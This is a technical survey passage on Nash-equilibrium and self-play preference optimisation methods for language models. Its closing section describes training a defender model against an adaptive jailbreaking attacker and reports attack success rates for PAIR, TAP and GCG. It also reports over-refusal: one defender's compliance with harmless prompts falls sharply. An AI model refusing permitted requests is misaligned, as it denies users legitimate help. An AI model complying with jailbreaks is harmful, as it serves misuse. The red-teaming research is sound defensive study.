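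Average-iterate convergence means that the average of the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium. To use this average policy, a developer would have to keep every saved model and pick one at random for each prompt. Last-iterate convergence means that the final model itself approaches the equilibrium, which is much more practical.

Swamy and colleagues tested SPO on small choice problems and simulated robots, and left language models for future work. One test used cyclic preferences over the direction in which a four-legged robot ended up. The robot kept sweeping out full circles as training went on, and only its average behaviour matched the equilibrium. The practical version of SPO returns the saved policy that does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't cover that choice.

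### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues use the KL penalty to make the last policy converge. Their approach, Nash learning from human feedback, first trains a preference model. Given enough data and capacity, the model's estimate for a pair of answers doesn't depend on which other answers were in the dataset, whereas Bradley-Terry scores can.

The algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a family of methods that improve an objective in steps while penalising each step's distance from where it started. In each round it blends the current policy with the reference model:

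m_t(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y | x)^(ηβ)

The next policy then improves on this mixture, which is both its starting point and its opponent:

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ m_t(y | x) · exp(η · P(y beats m_t))

Each round multiplies the distance to the penalised equilibrium by at most 1 − ηβ and adds an error of at most 2η². If η shrinks over time at the right rate, then after T rounds

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (β² · (T + 1))

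At β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a divergence of at most 0.1 after about 8,000 rounds, if every round uses the exact win rate of every possible answer. It is therefore more useful as a justification for the form of the update than as an estimate of how long training will take.

The version for language models uses samples. The policy writes one answer y, and an approximate mixture writes a rival y′. Computing the true mixture over whole answers is impossible, so the code blends the two models' log-probabilities one token at a time, which gives a slightly different distribution. The preference model compares the answers, and the update moves the policy along

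∇log π(y | x) · [P(y beats y′) − ½ − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

The reference model's share of the mixture can be adjusted. At 0% the policy plays against itself, and at 100% it learns the best reply to the reference model. In the original summarisation experiment, shares between 12.5% and 37.5% worked best. A variant, Nash-EMA, replaces the mixture with a model whose parameters are a moving average of the policy's past parameters.

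### Online IPO and IPO-MD

Nash-MD directly changes the probability of only one answer in each pair. Calandriello and colleagues show that the ordinary IPO loss can target the same equilibrium while using both answers. In online IPO, the current policy generates both answers and a preference model compares them.

It follows from IPO's derivation that, for any fixed sampler μ, the IPO loss is lowest at the best reply to μ. In online IPO, μ is the current policy, so the gradient is zero only when the policy is its own best reply, which is true only of the penalised equilibrium. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that, on average, the gradient of online IPO points in the same direction as gradient ascent in the penalised game against a copy of the current policy.

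Online DPO doesn't have this property. With two answers, its fixed point differs from the equilibrium unless raters are evenly split. If 60% of raters prefer A, the reference model is neutral and β is 0.1, online IPO settles on a policy that chooses A 73% of the time. Online DPO, trained on the preference probabilities, settles on one that chooses A 98% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, RLHF's solution is a fixed point of online DPO, so online DPO still optimises a reward.

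IPO-MD combines the IPO loss with Nash-MD's sampling. It samples both answers from the mixture of the policy and the reference model, and has the same fixed point as the sampled version of Nash-MD. If the reference model's share of the mixture is s, the mixture at the fixed point, not the trained policy, is the equilibrium of a game with penalty β/(1 − s). With s = 0.25 and β = 0.1, that penalty is about 0.13.

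These results identify where training would stop. They don't prove that it gets there.

### Direct Nash optimisation

The next three methods work in rounds. The current policy writes a large batch of answers, a judge compares them, and the model then minimises a loss on that batch to obtain the next policy. Write w_t(y) for the win rate of y against π_t, and h_t for the log-ratio gap measured from π_t instead of π_ref. The multiplicative weights update implies that

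h_t(y, y′) = η · (w_t(y) − w_t(y′))

for every pair of answers, so a loss that is lowest when this equation holds can stand in for the update, just as DPO's loss stands in for RLHF.

*Direct Nash Optimization* (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) fits this equation with a logistic loss. DNO treats σ(w_t(y) − w_t(y′)) as the correct probability that y wins and σ(h_t/η) as the policy's prediction, then minimises the cross-entropy between them. This is DPO with soft labels and π_t as the reference model. The pairs may come from the current policy or from elsewhere, such as a stronger model.

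DNO's convergence to the unpenalised equilibrium holds only for the average policy. Rosset and colleagues emphasise a second guarantee, that each exact round beats the one before:

P(π_{t+1} beats π_t) ≥ ½ + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η

They describe this as monotonic improvement, but a new policy can beat the previous one without getting closer to the equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors step above, the new policy beats the old one 50.8% of the time, but the rival that always gives C beats the new policy 63.9% of the time, up from 62.5% against the old one.

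The practical version differs considerably from the exact one. In each round:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 supplies another.
2. GPT-4 also acts as the judge and ranks the answers by pairwise wins.
3. The code keeps only pairs with a large difference in win rate.
4. The model trains on these pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, using π_t as the reference model.

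The last step treats every label as certain. In the exact version, a soft label cannot exceed about 0.73, because win rates differ by at most 1 and σ(1) ≈ 0.73. Rosset and colleagues justify the change by rescaling the step size and discarding close pairs, and they acknowledge that the result resembles iterative DPO.

### SPPO

*Self-play preference optimisation* is also the name of a different method, SPPO, from *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). It starts from the same multiplicative update as SPO but replaces reinforcement learning with a squared loss on each answer. The current policy writes K answers to a prompt, a preference model compares every pair, and each answer's average result gives an estimated win rate ŵ(y). The next policy minimises

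[log(π(y | x)/π_t(y | x)) − η · (ŵ(y) − ½)]²

averaged over the sampled answers. (The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) prints the square around the win-rate term alone, which can't be right.)

The ½ replaces a normalising term that would require summing over all possible answers. The approximation is good for small steps because the policy's average win rate against itself is one half. In the rock-paper-scissors step with η = 1, the term's exact value is 0.504.

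With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons has a target log-ratio of +0.3, which would make it 35% more likely. An answer that wins 20% has a target of −0.3, which would make it 26% less likely. Unlike the DPO and IPO losses, which depend only on the gap between two answers' log-ratios, SPPO's loss rises if a winning answer becomes less likely.

*Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives a version for single labels. With the same approximation, the target is η/2 for the chosen answer and −η/2 for the rejected one.

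SPPO's guarantee, like SPO's, is for the average policy in the unpenalised game. Each round limits the distance only from the previous policy, so the model can end up far from where it began after several rounds. *RSPO* (2025) points out that this is risky when the judge is weak. One common judge, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters and may be wrong about answers unlike those it trained on. RSPO therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the original reference model. *S-SPPO* (2026) instead corrects the estimated win rates, which are poorly calibrated, by adjusting them according to how similar the winning and losing answers are in meaning.

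### INPO

DNO and SPPO both need win rates, and estimating them by comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid this with the substitution that IPO uses. Their method, INPO, solves the penalised game with the update

π_{t+1}(y | x) ∝ π_t(y | x)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y | x)^(ηβ) · exp(η · P(y beats π_t))

This is close to Nash-MD, but the opponent is the current policy, which is easier to sample from than a mixture. Let h_mix be the log-ratio gap measured from the blend of π_t and π_ref in this formula. The loss is

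(h_mix − η/2)²

averaged over pairs that the current policy wrote, with one win-or-loss label each. As with IPO, replacing win rates by labels changes the average loss only by a constant. Each round is in effect an IPO problem with the blend as its reference model and 1/η as its penalty.

If η equals 1/β, the blend is the reference model, and each round solves the original IPO problem on fresh answers. That step can be too large. For example, in strict rock-paper-scissors with a uniform reference model and β = 0.1, this choice gives η = 10 and the policy oscillates. With any η below about 2.1, a policy near the equilibrium spirals in towards it.

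Zhang and colleagues prove that the strongest competing policy's advantage over the average policy falls as 1/√T. They also prove last-iterate convergence at a rate of 1/T, provided that η shrinks over time and no intermediate policy moves any answer's log-probability too far from the reference model's.

In the experiments, the model wrote eight answers to each prompt. A knockout tournament picked a best and a worst answer with 11 comparisons, and training used only those two. This saves comparisons, but the derivation of the loss requires the two answers to be independent draws from the policy, and answers selected this way are not.

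### Magnetic and extragradient methods

Last-iterate results for the penalised game leave two problems. Convergence can be slow, and the penalised equilibrium isn't the policy that no rival outvotes.

*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) addresses the second problem by periodically replacing the reference model, called the magnet because each update pulls the policy towards it. While the magnet is fixed, each exact update shrinks the distance to the penalised equilibrium by a factor of at least 1 + ηβ. Once the policy is close to that equilibrium, the policy becomes the new magnet and training starts again. Wang and colleagues prove that the sequence of penalised equilibria approaches an unpenalised one, but they don't bound the number of stages this takes.

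With two answers, this works the same way as the earlier repeated IPO, in which each policy became the next reference model, and the winner's share approaches 100%. That procedure oscillated when preferences formed a cycle, so each stage needs to settle. In the rock-paper-scissors example, where the first magnet gives A half the time, the divergence from the true equilibrium falls from 0.057 to 0.006 after one settled stage.

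*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) changes the update instead. In each round, the method takes a trial step and measures win rates against the resulting policy. It then returns to the starting point and takes the real step using those win rates, so the update responds to an estimate of the opponent's next policy.

Using win rates against the trial policy helps even without a penalty. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the plain update raised the divergence from 0.057 to 0.061. With the same step size, the update that uses these win rates lowered it to 0.053.

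The known guarantees, most of which Zhou and colleagues compare, are as follows:

| Method | Game | Which policy converges | Rate with exact updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | Unpenalised | Average | 1/√T |
| DNO | Unpenalised | Average | Inherited from SPO |
| Nash-MD | Penalised | Last | 1/T |
| Online IPO, IPO-MD | Penalised | Not proved | Fixed point only |
| INPO | Penalised | Last | 1/T |
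| Magnetic preference optimisation | Penalised | Last | Geometric |
| Magnetic, with moving magnet | Unpenalised | Last | No bound |
| EGPO | Penalised | Last | Geometric |
| EGPO, with a tiny β | Unpenalised | Last | About 1/T |

A geometric rate means that each round removes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance. For EGPO that fraction is ηβ, but the theorem holds only if η is at most 1/(β + 2|Y| + 1), where |Y| is the number of possible answers. With 1,000 answers and β = 0.1, the upper bound on the distance takes about 14,000 rounds to halve, and a language model has far more possible answers. Noise in the win rates leaves a constant error but doesn't slow convergence.

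Methods that minimise a new loss in every round can't do so exactly with a neural network, and the errors may build up. EGPO avoids this problem, regardless of its convergence rate. Zhou and colleagues show that single gradient steps on a variant of the online IPO loss produce EGPO's updates. The variant draws each pair uniformly from all possible answers and compares both with a third answer from the policy. Uniform sampling would produce gibberish from a language model, so their code approximates it with varied samples from the current policy.

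Most of these theorems also treat the preference probabilities as known. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can learn them only by paying for comparisons, and that the current policy determines which answers are compared. Its method adds an explorer policy, which searches for rivals that the existing comparisons cover poorly.

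### Which fault in DPO do these methods target?

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), another method from 2024, is also called self-play but has no preference game. It uses a DPO-style loss in which the chosen answer is always a human-written demonstration and the rejected answer comes from the model's previous round. Because the source of each answer determines its label, the method needs no judge. Training reaches its fixed point when the model's answers have the same distribution as the demonstrations. SPIN therefore trains the model to imitate demonstrations more closely, and a policy that matches them could still lose to a rival policy in a preference vote.

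The game-theoretic papers mostly object to DPO's reliance on a reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that for some cyclic preferences neither DPO nor RLHF finds the minimax winner, and add that offline training lets errors compound over a long sequence of decisions. Rosset and colleagues also object on the grounds of cycles, and argue that a reward learned from old answers becomes unreliable as the policy changes. Zhang and colleagues present INPO as a way to drop the Bradley-Terry assumption that DPO shares with RLHF. *S-SPPO* describes SPPO as a remedy for DPO's limitations because SPPO works directly with preference probabilities.

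Munos and colleagues criticise reward models in general, and Calandriello and colleagues mainly aim to connect IPO with Nash-MD. The magnetic and extragradient methods are meant to fix faults in the earlier game-theoretic methods, mainly the need to average many models and the slow or incomplete convergence of the final model.

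## Which failures do the game-theoretic methods repair?

A game-theoretic method usually changes several parts of offline DPO at once. It trains on newly generated answers, uses an AI judge, replaces DPO's loss, and often measures each update from the previous policy instead of the original reference model. It also targets a different policy, the Nash equilibrium. If it scores higher than DPO, any of these changes could be the reason.

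| Failure | Does the game repair it in theory? | Experimental evidence | What deserves the credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences look certain | Yes, while the original KL penalty stays | Indirect | A bounded payoff, as in IPO |
| Chosen answers become less likely | Only with SPPO's loss | Indirect | A squared loss on each answer |
| Answers the data never covered | No, the game needs more coverage | Mixed | Fresh data and deliberate exploration |
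| The worse answer stays on top | Only if the reference model moves | Image models, and weakly language models | The moving reference |
| The policy can't express the target | No | No direct test | Fresh data, for part of the problem |
| People disagree | It applies majority rule where a majority winner exists | Worked examples only | The equilibrium |
| Preferences form cycles | Yes | Small simulated games | The equilibrium |

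### Preferences that look certain

The game's payoff is bounded, as in IPO. With two answers and a unanimous preference, the penalised equilibrium is offline IPO's optimum. The repair that comes from bounding the payoff needs neither an opponent nor fresh data.

Methods that don't penalise distance from the original reference model lose this protection over several rounds. In the same example, each exact round of SPPO widens the gap by η/2, so the losing answer's probability approaches zero, as it does under DPO. The practical version of DNO keeps DPO's loss, so it has no finite target for the gap even within one round.

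An AI judge can also make a preference look more certain than it is. *S-SPPO* attributes many of SPPO's breakdowns to judges that confidently pick an arbitrary winner between two answers with the same meaning. It forces a tie in such cases. This corrects the labels, and developers could do the same for DPO with soft labels.

### Chosen answers that become less likely

The losses of online IPO, INPO and DNO depend only on the gap between two answers, so both answers can lose probability while the loss falls. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), who introduced SPPO, claim that it raises the log-likelihood of chosen answers, which DPO and IPO do not readily do. This is true at the minimum of SPPO's loss, where an answer that wins more than half its comparisons must be more likely than it was under the previous policy, but it isn't true of every training step before that minimum.

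In the earlier three-token example, the chosen token starts at 80% and training changes only the hidden state. With single labels and η = 0.2, SPPO's targets are log-ratios of +0.1 for the chosen token and −0.1 for the rejected one. Both tokens start equally far from their targets, so the first update has the same direction as DPO's and the chosen token loses probability. As the rejected token nears its target, the push against it fades, while the push in favour of the chosen token persists. The chosen token dips to about 79% and then climbs to 88%, whereas under DPO it would keep falling.

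This repair comes from giving each answer a separate target, which would also work on an old dataset, but only if the target is reachable. With η = 1 and a single label, the chosen answer's target is +0.5, which an answer cannot reach if it already has more than 61% of the probability. One-word answers can come near that limit, though long answers never do.

### Answers the data never covered

Judging newly sampled answers can correct a policy that has drifted towards answers outside the original data. But an equilibrium policy must not lose to any rival policy, including those whose answers nobody has compared.

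*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) presents Best-of-Nash, a method that leaves the model's parameters alone and changes only how it picks a reply. The method samples N answers from a base model, has a preference model compare every pair, computes the equilibrium of the game defined by these comparisons, and draws the reply from that equilibrium. The paper measures the result by its duality gap, which is twice the amount by which the strongest rival's win rate against it exceeds 50%.

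Let ε be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of answers from the base model, and let C_uni be the largest value that the coverage coefficient C(π) takes for any policy. With at least 4 · log(2/ε) · C_uni samples,

duality gap ≤ 3 · ε · C_uni

There are also cases in which every method has a gap of at least ε · C_uni / (2√2), so a better method could improve only the constant. With a scalar reward model, the best achievable error is proportional to ε · √C(π*), where π* is the policy one wants to match. The gap in the game therefore grows linearly with the coverage coefficient instead of with its square root, and it depends on the worst-covered policy instead of on π* alone.

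The linear dependence arises because the average error can be small even when one comparison is badly wrong. Suppose the base model gives K answers equal probability, so that C_uni = K. A reward error on one answer affects one sample in K, so it can be as large as ε√K. A preference error on one pair affects only 2 of every K² sampled pairs, so it can be as large as εK/√2. With 100 answers and ε = 0.001, the reward error can reach 0.01 and the preference error 7 percentage points. In the lower-bound construction, the preference model puts one answer narrowly ahead of all the others, but a second answer may in fact narrowly beat it, and the equilibrium depends on that single comparison.

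In their experiments, a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B wrote 64 answers to each of 100 prompts per dataset. An AI judge compared the selected reply with a reference answer, counting a draw as half a win:

| Dataset | Base model | Best-of-Nash |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 62.9% | 73.5% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 68.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 48.8% |

On the summaries, this method roughly matched a DPO-trained version of the same model. However, each reply takes 2,016 comparisons. The table also compares one ordinary sample with an answer selected from 64, so it doesn't show how much the equilibrium adds beyond choosing among many answers. Hosseini and colleagues note that the method can't recover good answers that the base model almost never gives.

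Training could make such answers more likely, but only if it samples them. Nan and colleagues prove that INPO may not. In their worst-case example, INPO trains for T rounds on n pairs per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, its duality gap stays above a fixed constant throughout, as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4β))

At β = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this allows about 900 million pairs without success. At β = 0.1 the condition can't hold, so the result doesn't apply. Online DPO has a similar weakness under the Bradley-Terry model, so the problem comes from how both methods choose their samples.

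The remedy, ENPO, combines the explorer policy mentioned earlier with a term resembling supervised fine-tuning that keeps the new policy close to the previous one. Its guarantee no longer depends exponentially on 1/β, but the number of comparisons in round t grows as t³.

A lighter version, DENPO, approximates the explorer. Nan and colleagues compared it with INPO and with XPO, an exploratory form of online DPO. Each method trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds on 20,000 prompts per round, with labels from the same reward model. These are averages over three runs, with length-corrected win rates for AlpacaEval 2:

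| Method | Step size η | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 28.6% | 36.4% |
| XPO | – | 40.8% | 45.3% |
| INPO | 133 | 45.8% | 50.8% |
| INPO | 1,067 | 26.8% | 17.7% |
| DENPO | 133 | 44.3% | 50.7% |
| DENPO | 1,067 | 47.9% | 55.1% |

At the smaller step size, DENPO had no advantage over INPO. It outperformed INPO at the larger step size, where INPO broke down and its target gap is about 530 in a single round. DENPO's extra term, which keeps the policy close to its predecessor, could explain much of this difference, and the comparison doesn't separate the term's effect from that of exploration. The methods also generated different numbers of answers per prompt, although Nan and colleagues report that DENPO still outperforms INPO when both use the same amount of compute.

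### A worse answer that stays on top

At the same β, the penalised game can keep a policy closer to a biased reference model than DPO does. In the earlier example, 62% of raters prefer the better of two answers, and the reference model gives that answer log-odds of −8. With β = 0.1, DPO's optimum raises the log-odds to −3, because a 62% preference is 0.5 on the Bradley-Terry scale and DPO divides this by β. The penalised game instead divides the margin over an even vote, 0.62 − 0.5 = 0.12, so its equilibrium raises the log-odds by only 1.2, to −6.8. At that point the policy still gives the worse answer almost 900 times as often as the better one.

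Measuring each round from the previous policy overcomes this. If η is 10 and nothing pulls the policy back to the original reference model, every round adds another 1.2, and the better answer leads after seven rounds. Iterative DPO can do the same by updating its reference model.

The clearest experimental support comes from image generators. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, adapted INPO to diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. The model made eight images per prompt, five automatic scorers ranked them, and training used the images with the best and worst average rank. The loss was logistic, as in DPO, but its reference was a blend of the original model and the previous policy. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, changing the original model's share of the blend had this effect on ImageReward, one of the five scores:

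| Original model's share | ImageReward |
|---|---|
| 100% (online DPO) | 0.69 |
| 89% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.89 |
| 33% | 0.78 |
| 11% | 0.81 |

The half-and-half version's images beat the untrained model's an average of 78.5% of the time across all five scorers on one set of test prompts, compared with 74.8% for online DPO. With the larger SDXL model, the figures were 77.7% and 74.2%. The same scorers supplied both the training labels and the final evaluation, so part of the gain may come from exploiting their errors.

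This result doesn't depend on cycles, because the average rank puts each set of eight images in a single order. It doesn't depend on a squared loss either, since results got substantially worse when Hu and colleagues replaced the logistic loss with INPO's squared one. On CLIP, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, the win rate fell from 60.3% to 54.8%. They explain that INPO's derivation assumes the winner of each pair varies at random according to the preference probability, whereas a ranking by score always gives the same winner.

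For language models, Zhang and colleagues tested whether INPO should keep any pull towards the original reference model. Removing that pull lowered the win rate from 42.6% to 41.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 37.8% to 36.5% on Arena-Hard. A moving reference helps, but a weak pull towards the original still seems worth keeping.

### A policy that cannot express the target

The convergence proofs assume that the policy can represent the updates. Nan and colleagues state this as a condition, and Zhou and colleagues meet it by giving every answer its own adjustable score. A policy with too little capacity can fail to reach an equilibrium, just as it can fail to reach the best policy for a reward.

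Self-play removes the dependence on an old dataset's mix of pairs. In the earlier example of a policy with one adjustable number, DPO made the best answer, B, less likely when nearly all the comparisons were between A and C. Self-play starts with all three answers equally common. B then wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 50%, so the first update makes B more likely. But DPO also made B more likely when the dataset contained all three pairs equally often, so the improvement comes from the new mix of pairs.

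### Disagreement and cycles

This repair comes from the equilibrium itself. In the earlier 60-40 example, the unpenalised equilibrium always gives A, the majority winner, however often C appeared in the old data, whereas DPO and IPO can favour B. When preferences form a cycle, the equilibrium spreads probability across the answers. Hosseini and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Maura-Rivero and others that connects equilibrium policies to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that chooses the winner at random with suitably balanced probabilities.

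An equilibrium can't represent how much people care, because votes don't record it. In the earlier example of three groups of readers, the medium summary has the lowest average value. DPO made it only slightly more likely than the others, but the unpenalised equilibrium always produces it. Training towards an equilibrium can therefore do worse than DPO in a particular case, despite the better worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved.

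Some variants change the players in the game. According to Nan and colleagues, MaxMin-RLHF (2024) infers groups of raters, learns a reward for each group and trains towards whichever group the policy currently serves worst. This protects minorities more directly than a majority vote does, but it requires identifying the groups and using reward models again. Another variant, MNPO, adds several opponents, such as past policies. This exposes the policy to a wider range of rivals but doesn't measure how strongly raters prefer one response over another.

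Evidence that the algorithms find equilibria comes mostly from small games with known preferences. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, EGPO's distance from the penalised equilibrium shrank geometrically, as their theorem predicts. Its advantage over other methods was largest at β = 0.01, the setting closest to the unpenalised game. The sampled version of Nash-MD converged only when β was large.

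They also trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on safety prompts, with another Gemma model defining the true preferences. Magnetic preference optimisation beat the reference model slightly less often than Nash-MD did (70 to 72% against 73%), yet it won 51 to 54% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD. These preferences don't form a cycle, because both trained models beat the reference model, although Zhou and colleagues call them non-transitive. No single Bradley-Terry score per model fits these win rates, but averaging over prompts can cause this mismatch even if every individual prompt fits Bradley-Terry.

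### Do fresh answers and a good judge explain the gains?

A sceptic can argue that the equilibrium adds little in practice. Many experiments use a judge that scores answers on one scale, so there are no preference cycles to resolve. Zhang and colleagues also regard the practical version of DNO as a form of online DPO.

Their own 2024 experiments offer a useful test. Iterative DPO, SPPO and INPO all started from the same fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, and INPO trained for three rounds with new prompts in each. Labels came either from a reward model or from a preference model, which can express cycles:

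| Method | Judge during training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 16.0% | 10.2% |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3% | 24.2% |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6% | 34.7% |
| Iterative DPO | Preference model | 28.5% | 29.6% |
| SPPO | Preference model | 32.8% | 29.2% |
| INPO | Preference model | 42.6% | 37.8% |

These scores are out of date as a measure of what models can do, but they are still useful for comparing methods. AI judges favour long answers, and only the AlpacaEval 2 figures are corrected for length.

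With the reward model as judge, iterative DPO achieved a little over half of INPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2, so fresh answers and a judge explain much of the improvement. The rest can't come from resolving cycles, because a reward model's scores put all answers in one order. INPO's lead over DPO also didn't grow consistently when the judge's preferences could be cyclic, rising from 9 to 14 points on AlpacaEval 2 but falling from 10.5 to 8 on Arena-Hard. INPO's loss and moving reference are more likely to explain the rest of the gain.

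Zhang and colleagues take the better results with the preference model as evidence for dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption. But they also cite work in which preference models beat reward models on RewardBench, which tests how well judges pick the better answer. This suggests the simpler explanation that the preference model was a more accurate judge, which would help any method. The differences on six academic benchmarks were small. The starting model averaged 55.5, iterative DPO 58.8, SPPO 59.5 and INPO 60.0. INPO's lead over iterative DPO came almost entirely from instruction following and truthfulness.

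Methods with similar equilibrium targets can also perform differently. The earlier summarisation experiment that compared online IPO with online DPO also included the sampled version of Nash-MD. Online IPO beat Nash-MD 62.1% of the time, while online DPO and Nash-MD were about even. In the Gemma experiment by Zhou and colleagues, Nash-MD beat the reference model 73% of the time when implemented through a variant of the IPO loss, but only 55% of the time in its usual sampled form. EGPO beat the reference model 77% of the time. How a method turns comparisons into updates seems to matter at least as much as which equilibrium it targets.

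The best reply to the sceptic is that these experiments hardly test whether a policy holds up against the strongest opponent anyone can find, as an equilibrium policy should. They measure win rates against fixed answers or other finished models. A direct test would train a new policy specifically to beat the finished model and report how often the new policy wins.

### Training against an attacker

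Safety training comes closer to such a test, because attackers do adapt to the model they face. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trains two separate language models together. An attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request while keeping its meaning, and a defender answers the rewritten version. The defender should help with harmless requests and give a safe alternative to harmful ones.

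The attacker earns its reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The game isn't zero-sum, because an attacker that gained whenever the defender lost could succeed by making the defender write gibberish. Each model generates outputs using a moving average of its past parameters, as in Nash-EMA. A judge compares pairs of these outputs, and both models train on the comparisons with a DPO or IPO loss.

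With Qwen2.5-7B as the defender, the success rate of PAIR fell from 45.0% to 7.2% after training, and that of TAP fell from 48.8% to 10.0%. Both attacks refine readable prompts against the target. GCG, which searches for strings that need not make sense to a reader, still succeeded 25.3% of the time, down from 61.6%.

The experiments also removed parts of the method one at a time. These are attack success rates for the same model on three fixed sets of attacks, so lower is better:

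| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPO loss | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| DPO loss | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| DPO, attacker not trained to break the defender | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| DPO, judge scores answers separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| DPO, answers from the current model | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |
| GRPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% |

Choosing between DPO's loss and IPO's made little difference. An adapting attacker helped, most clearly on WildJailbreak, but comparing answers side by side and sampling from the averaged model helped more. Training on completely fresh answers did worst on two of the three tests, and Paulus and colleagues suggest this is because the model overfits to its latest changes.

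The attacker's contribution is best understood as coverage of prompts. As in a Stackelberg game, the attacker commits to a prompt and the defender sees it before responding, so the defender's best reply doesn't depend on how the attacker chose that prompt. A defender that could learn every prompt separately would reach the same policy against any attacker that eventually tried them all. A real defender sees only a limited number of prompts, so a trained attacker helps by picking ones that expose the defender's current weaknesses.

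The added safety can make a model refuse harmless prompts too often. A Llama 3.1 8B defender's compliance with WildJailbreak's harmless prompts fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, although its scores on general benchmarks held up. The Qwen defender's compliance fell only from 100% to 94.4%.
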